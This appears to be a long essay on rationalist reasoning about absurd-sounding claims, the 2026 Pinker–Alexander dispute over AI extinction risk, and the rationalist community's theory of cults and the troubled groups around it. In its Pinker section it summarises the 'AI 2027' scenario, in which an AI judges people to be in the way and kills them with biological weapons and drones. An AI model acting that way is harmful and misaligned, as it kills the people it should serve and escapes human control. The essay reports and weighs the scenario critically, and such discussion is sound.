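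By 2013 Alexander was worried about the opposite mistake, being too easily persuaded by arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalled a friend in business who couldn't find employees with "the basic skill of believing arguments". The friend said that much of the point of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on rationalist techniques, was to find or create people who would believe something once it had been proved to them. Alexander nodded, but a few hours later he decided that this would be "the worst idea ever".

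Alexander changed his mind when he remembered Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit a theory that Venus had been a comet. As a young reader, Alexander had found Velikovsky obviously correct, then the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. This stopped when he read other crackpots, who also seemed to have proved their theories. But Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit, so most of the arguments that had convinced him had to be wrong.

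By Bayes' theorem, if a false argument is as likely to convince him as a true one, being convinced leaves the odds unchanged. The scoring rule supports a similar conclusion. At most one of ten incompatible theories of the Flood can be right. Somebody who gives each theory a 1% chance has an average penalty of at most 0.68, while somebody who says "I don't know" to all ten, giving each an even chance, has an average penalty of 1. The second person is also incoherent, since the chances of incompatible theories can't add up to more than 100%.

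Alexander thought that for most people, most of the time, refusing to follow clever arguments is the right policy. In his 2019 repost, Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he called it "a pretty useful social safety valve" that keeps engineers from becoming terrorists and doctors from adopting every exciting new study. But he was glad that some people lack it because, although they are more likely to end up as terrorists or homeopaths, they are also the only people who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

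Some of the original readers thought Alexander was giving up too early. One had been confused about AI, so she read papers and textbooks, talked to researchers she knew, and became fairly confident in her conclusions. She said that even a non-specialist can notice when a claim depends on five hypotheses instead of one. Someone replied that he knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as confident that global warming was a hoax. Another reader had followed the dispute between biologists and creationists and found that it eventually became clear who was right. Alexander answered that this dispute was unusual because experts had taken the trouble to rebut the creationists point by point, which historians rarely do for people like Velikovsky.

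The essay's reasoning justifies ordinary readers in not accepting the argument for AI catastrophe even if they can't say what is wrong with it, but it doesn't justify certainty that the argument is false. Alexander blurs this distinction when he says he would not admit "even the slightest possibility" that a clever pseudohistorian was right, since the Bayesian rule he cites only requires him to keep the probability he started with.

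He also chose to trust archaeology professors over his own judgment about ancient history. A reader who defers to experts in the same way can no longer dismiss AI risk. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Archaeologists can study Bronze Age remains, but AI researchers have no past extinction caused by AI to study. The survey is therefore good evidence that specialists don't find the idea absurd, but weaker evidence that 10% is the right number.

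### The skyscraper as long as Ireland

Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. He had earlier written a post making fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper the height of One World Trade Center and the length of Ireland, mainly for being absurd. This concerned a reader, and Alexander saw why, because he believed in AI risk, which many people find self-evidently absurd. In the new post he tries to explain how the two cases differ.

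His defence was that every argument relies somewhere on judging something absurd. If he had shown that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would still have been assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check that against other Saudi projects, but only by assuming that they have no secret construction technology. Nobody can question every assumption, so everyone has to trust an intuition at some point. He thought a blog post could fairly stop at the first point where readers agree, but shouldn't rely on intuition alone when they are divided. He remembered looking for rebuttals of a book on extrasensory perception and finding only people who laughed at it.

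That still left the problem of when to stop while thinking alone. Yudkowsky's three situations did not help much, Alexander wrote, because they cover only the rare cases where somebody hands you clear facts that contradict your intuition. He offered four parts of what he called "a mediocre answer":

- Make predictions and keep score. If things you call 1% likely happen a third of the time, you are dismissing things too soon.
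- Let people you trust challenge you, and look again when they do.
- Now and then, check something thoroughly even though you are sure of it.
- Ask why the belief came to your attention at all.

The first check is the most demanding. Under the logarithmic score, the person in Alexander's example has an average penalty of 2.2, more than twice that of someone who knows nothing, so Yudkowsky's remark about maximum entropy would be true here. The check can also show that the person using it predicts badly, but only from predictions that have come due.

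The fourth matters most for the religion charge. Neom deserves some attention only because a government plans to spend $500 billion on it. To dismiss the plan, Alexander had to explain why a government would do something so foolish, and he did so by calling the Saudi king a megalomaniac whom nobody dares to contradict. Critics of the rationalists do the same when they notice that clever people at AI companies say the world may end and explain it by a need for religion. Alexander admitted that his method was much like "Bulverism", explaining why your opponents believe something instead of showing that it is false, and that he hated it. If he may use this method, so may his critics, and each side then has to show that its explanation is true.

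### If every possible future is strange

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, argues that nobody can avoid an absurd-sounding view by choosing a more cautious one, because every available view is strange. He thinks AI could set off an explosion in productivity this century, and that people or their digital descendants might start to settle the galaxy soon afterwards. He says the strangeness of this view kept him sceptical for years, and he raises the objection that he seems far more likely to have delusions of grandeur than to be living at such a moment.

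Karnofsky then considers two more cautious views. The "conservative" thinks that it will all happen, but much later, perhaps after civilisation has collapsed and recovered many times over 100,000 years. That delay is less than a thousandth of one per cent of the universe's history of about 13.8 billion years, and is too small to fill a pixel on Karnofsky's chart of the galaxy. The "sceptic" thinks that it will never happen. Karnofsky lists ways the sceptic could be right, including that settling other planets is impossible, that humanity destroys itself first, or that hidden aliens would stop it. He puts their combined probability at more than 50%. But he thinks a person would need wild confidence about the limits of technology, or the choices of everybody who will ever live, to be nearly certain of them.

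The underlying difficulty is that the galaxy looks empty even though settling it looks feasible. Karnofsky says signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his mind, because they would suggest that something stops species from spreading and will stop humans too.

Ben Garfinkel, replying to the essay, doubted that the strangeness of the alternatives had much to do with whether Karnofsky was mistaken. He argued that the answer depends on how often people reason badly about their place in history, how often bad reasoning leads them to think they live at its turning point, and how likely it is that they really do. If, for illustration, errors lead 5% of thinkers to believe they live at the turning point, and 0.1% believe it because it is true, then about 98% of those who believe it are wrong (5 ÷ 5.1). Learning that a turning point 100,000 years away would also be remarkable does not change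 the 5% or the 0.1%. Garfinkel added that a turning point in one's own lifetime is psychologically quite different from one in the remote future. Millenarians are drawn to the belief that the turning point is near.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered that a person who accepts that humanity lives at a wildly unusual time, but denies that this century is decisive, has to accept a great improbability and also find a flaw in Karnofsky's argument. He thought it would be simpler to dispute that the time is unusual at all, which would probably mean denying that the stars are real or that people could ever reach them.

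Christiano is right that Karnofsky has refuted one easy reply, that history is never very unusual. But Karnofsky's essay argues on the scale of a galaxy, where a decade and a hundred millennia look the same. The difference between them is crucial to a government deciding whether to pause AI development. Garfinkel's objection matters most for that kind of decision, because it concerns the habit of expecting the great event soon.

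### Pinker against Alexander

In the autumn of 2026 the argument about absurdity became a public quarrel. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had been sceptical of AI doom since at least 2018. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him calling discussions of the subject "unmoored" from psychology, real AI and the history of technology. He accused participants of building a long chain of abstract reasoning out of one dubious assumption after another. The post called this harsh but not far from the blog's own view.

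A chain of reasoning does get weaker as it gets longer. If each of five steps is 80% likely given the ones before, the conclusion is 33% likely, and if each is only 50% likely, the conclusion is 3% likely. Pinker's criticism is therefore a good reason to examine the steps, but the length of the chain does not make its conclusion preposterous.

On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, writing that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous". Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates reward zingers and that bets should be "over verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion". He apologised for any offence and denied having called Alexander paranoid, but he stood by "preposterous" for most doom scenarios. His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only aim is to make paperclips and which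 uses human bodies as raw material.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied on 6 October with a list of Pinker's doubts:

| Year | Pinker's doubt, as Alexander reports it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI would not get much more intelligent than it was at the time of GPT-2 | OpenAI released several far more capable models |
| 2022 | Larger models would not get past failures such as miscounting trophies on a table | GPT-4 could add two and one, and GPT-5 solved harder problems |
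| 2023 | AI still couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted it would "improve exponentially" | A later OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow |

An independent account from the same year supports the 2022 entry. Aaronson (2022) wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker and three other sceptics were "more impressed by GPT-3's blunders", while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

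How bad Pinker's record is depends on how sure he was, and he gave no probabilities. If each doubt meant a 1% chance, someone who said "I don't know" three times, meaning 50% each time, gave the actual outcomes 125,000 times the probability he did (50 × 50 × 50). If "I doubt it" meant 30%, the ratio is less than 5. Alexander also picked the examples, so the complaint about Yudkowsky's self-selected sample applies to him too. It is weaker here because the three doubts concern the same question over four years and all erred in the same direction.

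Alexander concluded that progress will level off some day, but that nobody has a compelling argument for where, so there is no good reason to expect it to stop just short of human ability. Progress has not slowed since he wrote. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The argument that machines will not do some intellectual task because the idea sounds ridiculous has a very poor recent record.

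Pinker had a better argument. In the letter he described any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answered the first claim with evidence that abilities go together. Models that translate better also tend to write better sonnets and forecast politics better, often without special training, and psychologists have found a similar general factor in rats and primates. The second claim is harder to answer with mathematics. An AI could show astonishing ability by proving the Riemann hypothesis without learning any new facts about the world, but it would need many to design a plague that works. A proof also doesn't show that an AI's aims will conflict with human survival, that people will fail to notice or correct this, or that it will get the physical means to kill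 everyone.

On 23 November Pinker renewed his criticism in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which opens with an example of what he found incredible. It quotes "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of the scenario's endings, an AI spends about three months "tiling the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels". In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way. It silently infects almost everybody with biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, which is higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the Republican nomination in 2028.

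The passage is easy to laugh at, and readers are right to give that exact sequence of events almost no chance, because each added detail is one more thing that has to happen. But Alexander's estimate covers every way AI could cause extinction, at any date. Even if this scenario had a probability of one in 10,000, the total could still be 20% if there were enough others. Many readers will make the opposite mistake and find the story more believable because of the spray and the drones, although these details make it less probable. The comparison with Rubio shows that Alexander's number is startling but not that it is wrong, particularly as the nomination has a deadline and his estimate has none.

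Other sceptics use the word in the same way. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and another of the sceptics in the 2022 exchange, dismisses "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but grants that AI poses many real risks. In the headline he rejects extinction by 2030, not extinction at any time, so a reader could agree with it and still accept Alexander's estimate.

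Alexander and Pinker disagree about less than their insults suggest. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) observes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. By her account, Pinker is reassured because AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, whereas Alexander expects people to hand over control of such things themselves. Who is right depends on what companies, armies and governments will do, not on how strange extinction sounds. Evidence can accumulate well before any catastrophe, as institutions decide how much to let AI systems run without anyone who can switch them off.

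## The community's theory of how causes turn into cults, and its advice against it

People can make a sensible prediction and still belong to a group that would not notice if the prediction were wrong. In December 2007 Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays on how groups, such as his own readers, can get that way. *Death Spirals* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an online collection that includes these essays, describes hazards to groups "united around common interests and amazing shiny ideas", rationalist communities among them. Yudkowsky thought the parts of the process reinforce one another, but it is easiest to follow step by step.

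In the community's theory, cults start with ordinary people. They favour their own group over outsiders, and they are prone to the halo effect, in which one good quality, such as good looks, makes a person seem better in other ways, such as honesty. Then they meet an idea that seems good for everything. In *Affective Death Spirals*, Yudkowsky describes a communist who sees the wisdom of Marx in every hamburger he buys at McDonald's and every promotion he doesn't get. Each time he explains something with Marx's theory, it seems truer, which feels good, so he looks for more things to explain.

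Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. LessWrong's *Affective Death Spiral*, a reference page, puts the threshold at one: in a death spiral, each nice thing people say about the idea leads on average to more than one further nice thing. If each leads to k more, and k is below 1, a single compliment produces a total of

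1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

compliments. That is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9, but once k reaches 1 the total has no limit. In a group near the threshold, it could therefore matter a great deal whether the leader enjoys flattery or discourages it. Nobody has measured k for a real group, so the comparison shows how a spiral could happen but not how often one does.

The next step is a shock, such as a scandal or a failed prophecy, that makes some members leave. Yudkowsky's *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* names this step after a way of cooling a gas, in which the fastest atoms escape from a trap and the average energy of the rest falls. It argues that the first to leave are probably the relatively sceptical members who had been restraining the others. Suppose eight members of a group are 90% sure of the doctrine and two are only 40% sure, so that the average is 80%. If the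 two leave, the average rises to 90% although nobody has changed their mind. The eight now hear only one side and may become more extreme.

Finally, the members start to guard the doctrine. In *Guardians of the Truth*, Yudkowsky contrasts the Inquisition with the physicist Richard Feynman. Both believed that truth existed and mattered, but the inquisitors thought they already had it and could only protect it, so anyone who disagreed was a threat. Yudkowsky argues that chemists don't persecute people who deny that atoms exist, partly because anyone can repeat the experiments and partly because chemists are busy looking for new discoveries. He adds that a field that stops making progress "tends to turn mean".

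He applied this to his own subject, insisting that anyone who talked about "AI ethics" explain how AI would improve the world, and not just how to keep things from going wrong. He now wants AGI development to stop, so he has taken up the kind of goal he warned about. There may be excellent reasons to stop it, but people who spend their time preventing something have fewer chances to discover something that corrects them.

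### Ayn Rand's circle

Yudkowsky's fullest example is the group around Ayn Rand, the novelist who founded Objectivism, a philosophy of reason and individualism. According to *Guardians of Ayn Rand*, her admirers praised her more and more, and she enjoyed it too much to stop them. She began to judge people by whether they shared her tastes. After a friend said he liked Richard Strauss's music, she said she now understood why they could never be "real soulmates". She was having a secret affair with Nathaniel Branden, a leading follower, and expelled him when she learned he was also seeing another woman. Many moderates left once the affair became public, and her strongest supporters stayed. The Ayn Rand Institute now calls Objectivism a "closed system", meaning that nobody who disagrees with any of her works can be an Objectivist.

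The science writer Michael Shermer had blamed Rand's doctrine for the cult around her, particularly her belief that people can be certain of things. Yudkowsky disagreed, because chemists are nearly certain about atoms and have not formed a cult. He thought Rand's followers had simply behaved as people do. But Shermer could use Yudkowsky's own account of chemistry to reply that chemists can safely be certain because anyone can repeat their experiments, whereas no experiment could show that Strauss's music reveals a poor "sense of life". If certainty is dangerous mainly where nobody can check it, the content of a doctrine matters. This is relevant to AI risk, because nobody can run a repeatable experiment on human extinction.

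### The claim that every cause drifts

*Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* opens with a press report that Wikipedia's top administrators had become obsessed with banning critics. They had allegedly banned one productive contributor because an administrator took the productivity as a sign of spying. Yudkowsky wrote that for a cause to go this way, "it is sufficient that the adherents be human", so he saw no need to look for a hidden flaw in the goal of writing an encyclopaedia. He argued that a group needs continual effort to stay healthy, just as a house needs a running air conditioner to stay cooler than the air outside. Calling the cause "rationality" does not protect it, in his view, any more than a sign reading "Cold!" cools the house.

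One reader thought that a group devoted to reason must be a little safer than others, because it has publicly accepted a standard that critics can hold it to. Another answered that the group's members can redefine "rationality" to exclude whatever methods a critic uses. Both views are plausible, and they differ over who gets to apply the standard.

The comparison with heat makes the theory sound better supported than it is. Yudkowsky gives no count of how many causes drifted and how many didn't. The theory is also hard to refute as it stands, because any group that doesn't become a cult can be said to have resisted the natural drift. To test it, a researcher would have to follow many young groups for years, record what each did to resist, and see whether those that did little became more cult-like. The theory is still useful as a warning to members not to rely on a good cause to keep them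 sane.

Evaporative cooling is easier to test, and the evidence for it has weakened. Yudkowsky illustrated it with *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 study by Leon Festinger and two other psychologists. The group they studied expected a great flood and a rescue by flying saucer. One member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land, and the rest supposedly became more fervent. Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed archives to show that the members "quickly abandoned their beliefs afterward". The researchers had also fabricated psychic messages, and one of them had posed as a spiritual authority. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, pointed out that this should affect how readers see Yudkowsky's essay. If the group gave up its belief, there was no increase in fervor for evaporative cooling to explain.

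In 2011 a LessWrong user applied the idea to a polygamous Mormon sect whose leader was in prison for rape. Relatives of members said the sect had banned sex until the prison walls crumbled. But *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs current example* noted that only 1% of the members had left. Even if those people had believed nothing, their departure could have raised the average member's confidence by no more than about one percentage point. Something else made the sect stricter, and its leader, who could still issue orders from prison, seems a likelier cause.

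Yudkowsky also described a transhumanist mailing list where a small left-wing faction insulted the libertarians until most of them left. The list then moved to the left. Removing one wing of any group shifts its average towards the other, so this example does not show that the people who remain become more extreme, which is the more worrying half of the theory.

### Which advice an outsider can check

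Yudkowsky said that *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* was not a catalogue of techniques, and his advice is spread across several essays. *Two Cult Koans* gives some of it as parody. A novice fears he has joined a cult and asks his master, Ougi, for reassurance. Ougi promises him a full set of arguments if he first puts on a huge cowboy hat. Once the novice is wearing it, Ougi tells him that he was so anxious for comfort that an evil man could have charged him a hundred silver coins. The novice later becomes a master and forbids his students to quote him in debates.

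In *Cultish Countercultishness*, Yudkowsky gives more direct advice, telling readers to examine a group's habits one by one and see how it reasons. He says sleep deprivation or threats to beat dissenters are reason enough not to join, whether or not the group is called a "cult". The table separates advice that leaves evidence other people can see from advice that people follow only in their thoughts.

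| Advice | Source | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Judge work without knowing whose it is | *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* | Blinded review |
| Stay out of groups that deprive people of sleep or threaten dissenters | *Cultish Countercultishness* | Accounts by members and former members |
| "Study science, not just me!" | *Guardians of Ayn Rand* | Reading lists and citations |
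| Use the master's techniques without quoting the master | *Two Cult Koans* | How often members cite the founder |
| Tolerate dissent, and expel people well after it first seems justified | *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* | Records of bans and departures |
| Keep making discoveries | *Guardians of the Truth* | New results that other people can repeat |
| Ask how much cultishness there is and where, not whether there is any | *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* | Nothing, unless members publish the answer |
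| Be curious, and don't look for reassurance | *Two Cult Koans* | Nothing |
| Stop fearing that friends will find you weird | *Cultish Countercultishness* | Nothing |

The advice aimed most directly at the death spiral is nearly all mental. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Resist the Happy Death Spiral*, reposted a summary of it:

- Split the great idea into parts.
- Treat every added detail as a burden on the claim.
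- Think about causes and effects, not about how good or bad the idea feels.
- Don't keep rehearsing the evidence.
- Take no pleasure in claims whose main merit is that nobody can disprove them.

Yudkowsky advised against refusing to admire anything, and against hunting for faults in an idea until it stops feeling good. These rules are sensible, but a member in a death spiral has to apply them with judgement that the spiral has distorted, and nobody else can tell whether the member has followed them. A commenter under the summary proposed belonging to several groups whose views contradict one another, which is easier for others to see.

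Outsiders can partly check whether the community follows this advice and whether it works, and the results are mixed. LessWrong by default shows the author's name and the readers' score beside each post, which is the opposite of blinding. Members also still study the founder's writing closely. A reading group for Yudkowsky's Sequences at Lighthaven, a rationalist venue in Berkeley, announced its 89th meeting in July 2026, and the announcement linked to *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*. This doesn't make the group a cult, and its members may also read plenty of science, but it is not what the novice in the koan had in mind. When moderating online discussions, Yudkowsky kept a few articulate troublemakers so that milder critics wouldn't stand out, and he admitted that his approach to moderation "may not have served me too well in practice". The advice also did not stop a violent splinter sect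 from forming at the community's edge.

The other koan shows how hard it is to turn a parable into a practice. A novice complains that the robes at the rationality school make it look cultish, and Ougi answers by producing a wizard's hat. Once the novice has advanced, he will discuss rationality only in a clown suit. In the comments on *[SEQ RERUN] Two Cult Koans*, one reader was still mystified, and another explained that clothes have no effect on whether an argument is valid. That is true, but clothes can affect how readily students defer to a teacher, and a clown suit makes a teacher harder to revere.

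### Asking for reassurance

Yudkowsky was irritated when people asked him, "This isn't a cult, is it?" In *Cultish Countercultishness* he explains that they assume a group either is a cult or isn't. A nervous member might see sleep deprivation on a list of cult traits and conclude with relief that the group isn't a cult because it lets everyone sleep. Yudkowsky considers this a mistake because a group can have some of the traits without the others, and because a reassured member stops making the effort that keeps a group healthy. He said his own two causes, powerful AI and rationality, were at risk of turning into cults.

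Checklists for identifying cults don't settle much. Two LessWrong users applied the same two published checklists to the site, and one concluded that it was likely a cult while the other concluded that it probably wasn't.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that a real "Evil Guru" would also produce an elaborate argument that the group was not a cult, and he felt that he was reassuring people even when he told them the struggle never ends. His essays are therefore weak evidence that his group is healthy, since either a sincere leader or a cunning one could have written them. He advised readers to examine the group's reasoning and decide for themselves. This is reasonable advice for a newcomer with other friends and another job, but it is much harder to follow for someone whose friends, employer and landlord all belong to the community.

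### Gwern's case that cults barely work

Gwern, a pseudonymous researcher popular on LessWrong, came to a very different view while working for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Gwern (2013), in *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, argues from the academic literature that brainwashing hardly ever works and that cults lose nearly everyone they recruit. The best figures come from the sociologist Eileen Barker's work on the Unification Church, or Moonies. Of every 1,000 people who attended one of its overnight programmes in 1979, 900 had nothing more to do with it, 80 joined for more than a week, and fewer than 40 were still members two years later. Barker found no evidence that the church had kidnapped or confined recruits. Gwern reasons that if cults could control minds, they would have grown exponentially and taken over the world. The few people who stay usually do so because the group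 gives them something they value.

Gwern also reports that the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki disagreed and defended the idea of brainwashing. Zablocki pointed out that people who left some groups were shunned or lost property or parental rights, and he complained that cults had funded some of the scholars who cleared them. Barker was among several who had attended conferences that such groups subsidised. Her figures are still believable, since the Moonies never had more than a few thousand full-time members in the United States. But they mostly describe recruits who left early, while Zablocki was worried about established members, who can find it very hard to leave even a group that loses 96% of its recruits.

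Readers argued over whether these losses support evaporative cooling. One thought that cult leaders want devotion more than numbers, so creepy demands help them by driving away everyone but the fanatics. Someone replied that cults put enormous effort into recruiting, and that a gym can lose 99% of its New Year members without a charismatic leader driving away the uncommitted. The gym comparison is a good one because most of Barker's leavers were gone within a week, too soon to have been the moderates who restrained everyone else.

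Gwern wrote the notes for an organisation that critics have called a cult, which is a reason for caution, though anyone can look up the studies. The notes are also less reassuring than they seem, because Gwern's explanation of why converts stay is close to the critics' charge that believers are motivated by wanting a purpose and a place to belong.

### Effective altruists examine themselves

In October 2022 the Effective Altruism Forum user nadavb posted *EA may look like a cult (and it's not just optics)*, which begins by describing the movement as a suspicious outsider might. In that description, members recruit students, give away books by their leaders, pay newcomers' travel costs, and take advice from one another on careers and donations. Many live together, and some want only partners who belong. They are said to believe that the world may soon end, that they have a special role in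 saving it, and that a world without ageing or death may follow. nadavb concluded that effective altruism was not a cult in the extreme sense, but that its cult-like features were a real problem and not just bad publicity.

The post advised members to regard building a whole life around the movement as unhealthy, take conflicts of interest seriously, be careful about mixing work with sex or shared housing, and listen to outsiders who argue in a different style. Outsiders could check whether members follow some of this advice. When a reader who worked on outreach to high-school students asked what harm the cultishness did apart from bad publicity, the author listed groupthink, radical beliefs and other harms, but admitted that the whole post rested on "intuitions and anecdotal evidence".

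One commenter thought the word "cult" was hindering the discussion, and that if aggressive recruitment is bad, members should discuss the specific reasons why. The commenter added that cultishness would be a danger in itself only if groups with some cult-like traits tend to acquire more, and doubted that they do. This challenges Yudkowsky's theory, and nobody in the thread had data to settle the question. A 78-year-old newcomer with experience of cults admired the movement's approach to charity, but thought its concern with hostile AI and the distant future resembled Scientology, especially when members failed to admit how uncertain they were.

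Another commenter dismissed the worry by linking to Gwern's notes and saying that cults are much less harmful than people think. Somebody replied that they had just met a man who was building a compound overseas for his followers and who said he was using effective altruism as a platform to launch new religions. The notes show that such a man would probably recruit few people and keep fewer, but they don't rule out harm to those few. Using the notes to end the discussion is the search for reassurance that Yudkowsky had warned about.

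### "Phyg"

Some LessWrong users wrote "phyg" instead of "cult". They said they didn't want search engines to associate LessWrong with cults. "Phyg" is "cult" in rot13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The word appeared in the title of an April 2012 post, "Our Phyg Is Not Exclusive Enough".

The motive was understandable. A search engine that counts how often two words appear together can't distinguish an accusation from a careful discussion of one, so members would look worse the more openly they examined the problem. The disguise also hid little. Anyone could decode it, Yudkowsky's essays had "cult" in their titles, and in March 2012 LessWrong users were discussing a post called "Cult impressions of Less Wrong/Singularity Institute".

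Still, the practice shows that some members were managing the group's reputation in the same conversations in which they examined its reasoning. It also made a worried parent who searched for "LessWrong" and "cult" less likely to find what members had said on the subject. The practice is weak evidence of whether the group was a cult, since healthy groups dislike the word as much as unhealthy ones do. But it did not follow Yudkowsky's advice. In *Two Cult Koans*, Ougi tells the nervous novice that he is like a fighter who takes his eyes off the fight to check whether people find him ridiculous.

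## What happened in the groups that formed around the community

According to Brennan's article *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (*Asterisk* magazine, August 2025), the community has hosted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs since Yudkowsky published his warnings in 2007. Two ended up dealing with demons. Some apparently did no harm, but others left members traumatised, and one has links to six violent deaths.

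This record can show that Yudkowsky's advice was not enough to keep groups from going wrong, but not how many more would have gone wrong without it.

### Leverage, MIRI, CFAR and the Zizians

Leverage Research, which began in 2011, tried to make people much more capable by working out how they think. Its researchers lived and worked in shared houses, and the original project fell apart in 2019. In October 2021 a former member, Zoe Curzi, published an account of the harm she said it had done. In the LessWrong discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* (2021), someone who had spent a couple of months there in 2014 confirmed much of what she wrote. The visitor said people worked about 80 hours a week, believed that their founder's theory had "solved psychology", and planned to turn themselves into figures like Elon Musk and take over the world. The visitor had heard no talk of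 demons, but Brennan's interviewees describe it in detail. According to *About Leverage Research*, a LessWrong reference page, most people agree that Leverage harmed at least some members. They disagree about whether it was a cult or a group whose members were free to accept the risk of attempting something difficult.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, had kept quiet about her own experiences largely out of fear. She was encouraged by how well Curzi's essay was received, and published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). She had suffered a psychotic breakdown in 2017, and in a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), she wrote that MIRI's secrecy rules "contributed to my psychosis". MIRI's leaders had seemed to her to want her to see many AI organisations as trying to destroy the world within twenty years, and she took one exchange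 to imply that MIRI already knew of a working design for AGI. In a reply, her former employer accepted that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, so the dispute is about what caused her illness. The visitor to Leverage also rated several organisations on how far they distorted people's sense of reality, giving Leverage about 9 and none of the others, including MIRI and CFAR, more than 7.

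The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) faced a separate accusation over Brent Dill. Dill led a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus, and Brennan describes him as an alleged rapist. In the discussion of Curzi's essay, a critic claimed that people at CFAR had noticed harm and let it continue. A defender pointed to CFAR's public statement that its leaders acted as soon as they learned of the abuse, but should have learned of it sooner. Anna Salamon, a CFAR co-founder, wrote that she should have been "much quicker on the uptake".

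*A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, lists deaths involving the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists around Ziz LaSota. One member died during an attack on a California landlord in 2022, and the landlord was later killed. The parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead at their Pennsylvania home on December 31, 2022. A border patrol agent and another Zizian died in a shootout in Vermont in January 2025.

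Prosecutors charged Zajko in June 2026 with murdering her parents. She denies it and has suggested that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. Barmann (2026), in *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged*, reported that the district attorney said there was still no "smoking gun". Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering the border agent and could face the death penalty. In July her lawyer complained of having received little of the evidence after 18 months, and the court had set no hearing, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). LaSota faces gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland but has not been charged with killing anyone, according to the Associated Press. She denies that she and her friends are a cult. On 12 November, Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will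 represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported that she would represent herself in the federal gun case. None of these reports mentions a conviction for any of the six deaths.

### What members did all day

Brennan interviewed ten people associated with Black Lotus, Leverage, the Zizians and other groups, and spoke to others who knew the community in its early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included Brennan's exes, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend.

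People's accounts of daily life in the groups were the most revealing. People in or close to the harmful groups remembered constant talk about philosophy, psychology and one another. One described "really tense ten-hour conversations" about whether eating the last chip was a sign that you meant to let your comrades down. People from demanding groups that turned out well, such as Benton House, the first rationalist group house, described learning to drive, finding a first programming job or, in one case, scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

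Brennan concludes that groups do better when their work involves the outside world, and worse when members spend hours analysing one another. The best evidence comes from Leverage, whose teams shared a founder and a body of ideas. Teams with practical goals, such as developing a cryptocurrency, tended to stay fairly normal. Other teams held ten-hour "debugging" sessions that probed a person's mental obstacles, and even people within Leverage thought those teams were more like cults. CFAR also worked on psychology but didn't end up like Leverage. It tried most of its new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and dropped those that didn't seem to help.

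A group may talk about its feelings for ten hours because it is already falling apart, rather than the other way around. Steadier recruits may also have chosen to work on the cryptocurrency instead. The interviewees knew how each story had ended, which can affect what people remember. Even so, these long discussions are a more useful warning sign than most of those in Yudkowsky's essays, because a member's friends can notice when they take up a whole weekend.

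### Beliefs that people acted on

Many academics who study abusive groups think that control comes from threats, isolation or lack of sleep, and that the beliefs are excuses. Most of Brennan's interviewees made a point of disagreeing. At Leverage, the trouble grew out of Connection Theory, which was supposed to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Researchers practised "belief reporting", in which they resolved to tell the truth and then stated what they "really" believed. Someone briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. When the theory proved incomplete, researchers turned to bodywork and came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Eventually factions were fighting one another with occult rituals.

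Interviewees did not blame any single person for this. Black Lotus depended far more on Dill, who taught that people do everything for hidden, selfish reasons. One interviewee thought this teaching did more harm than the sexual violations or the pressure to take drugs.

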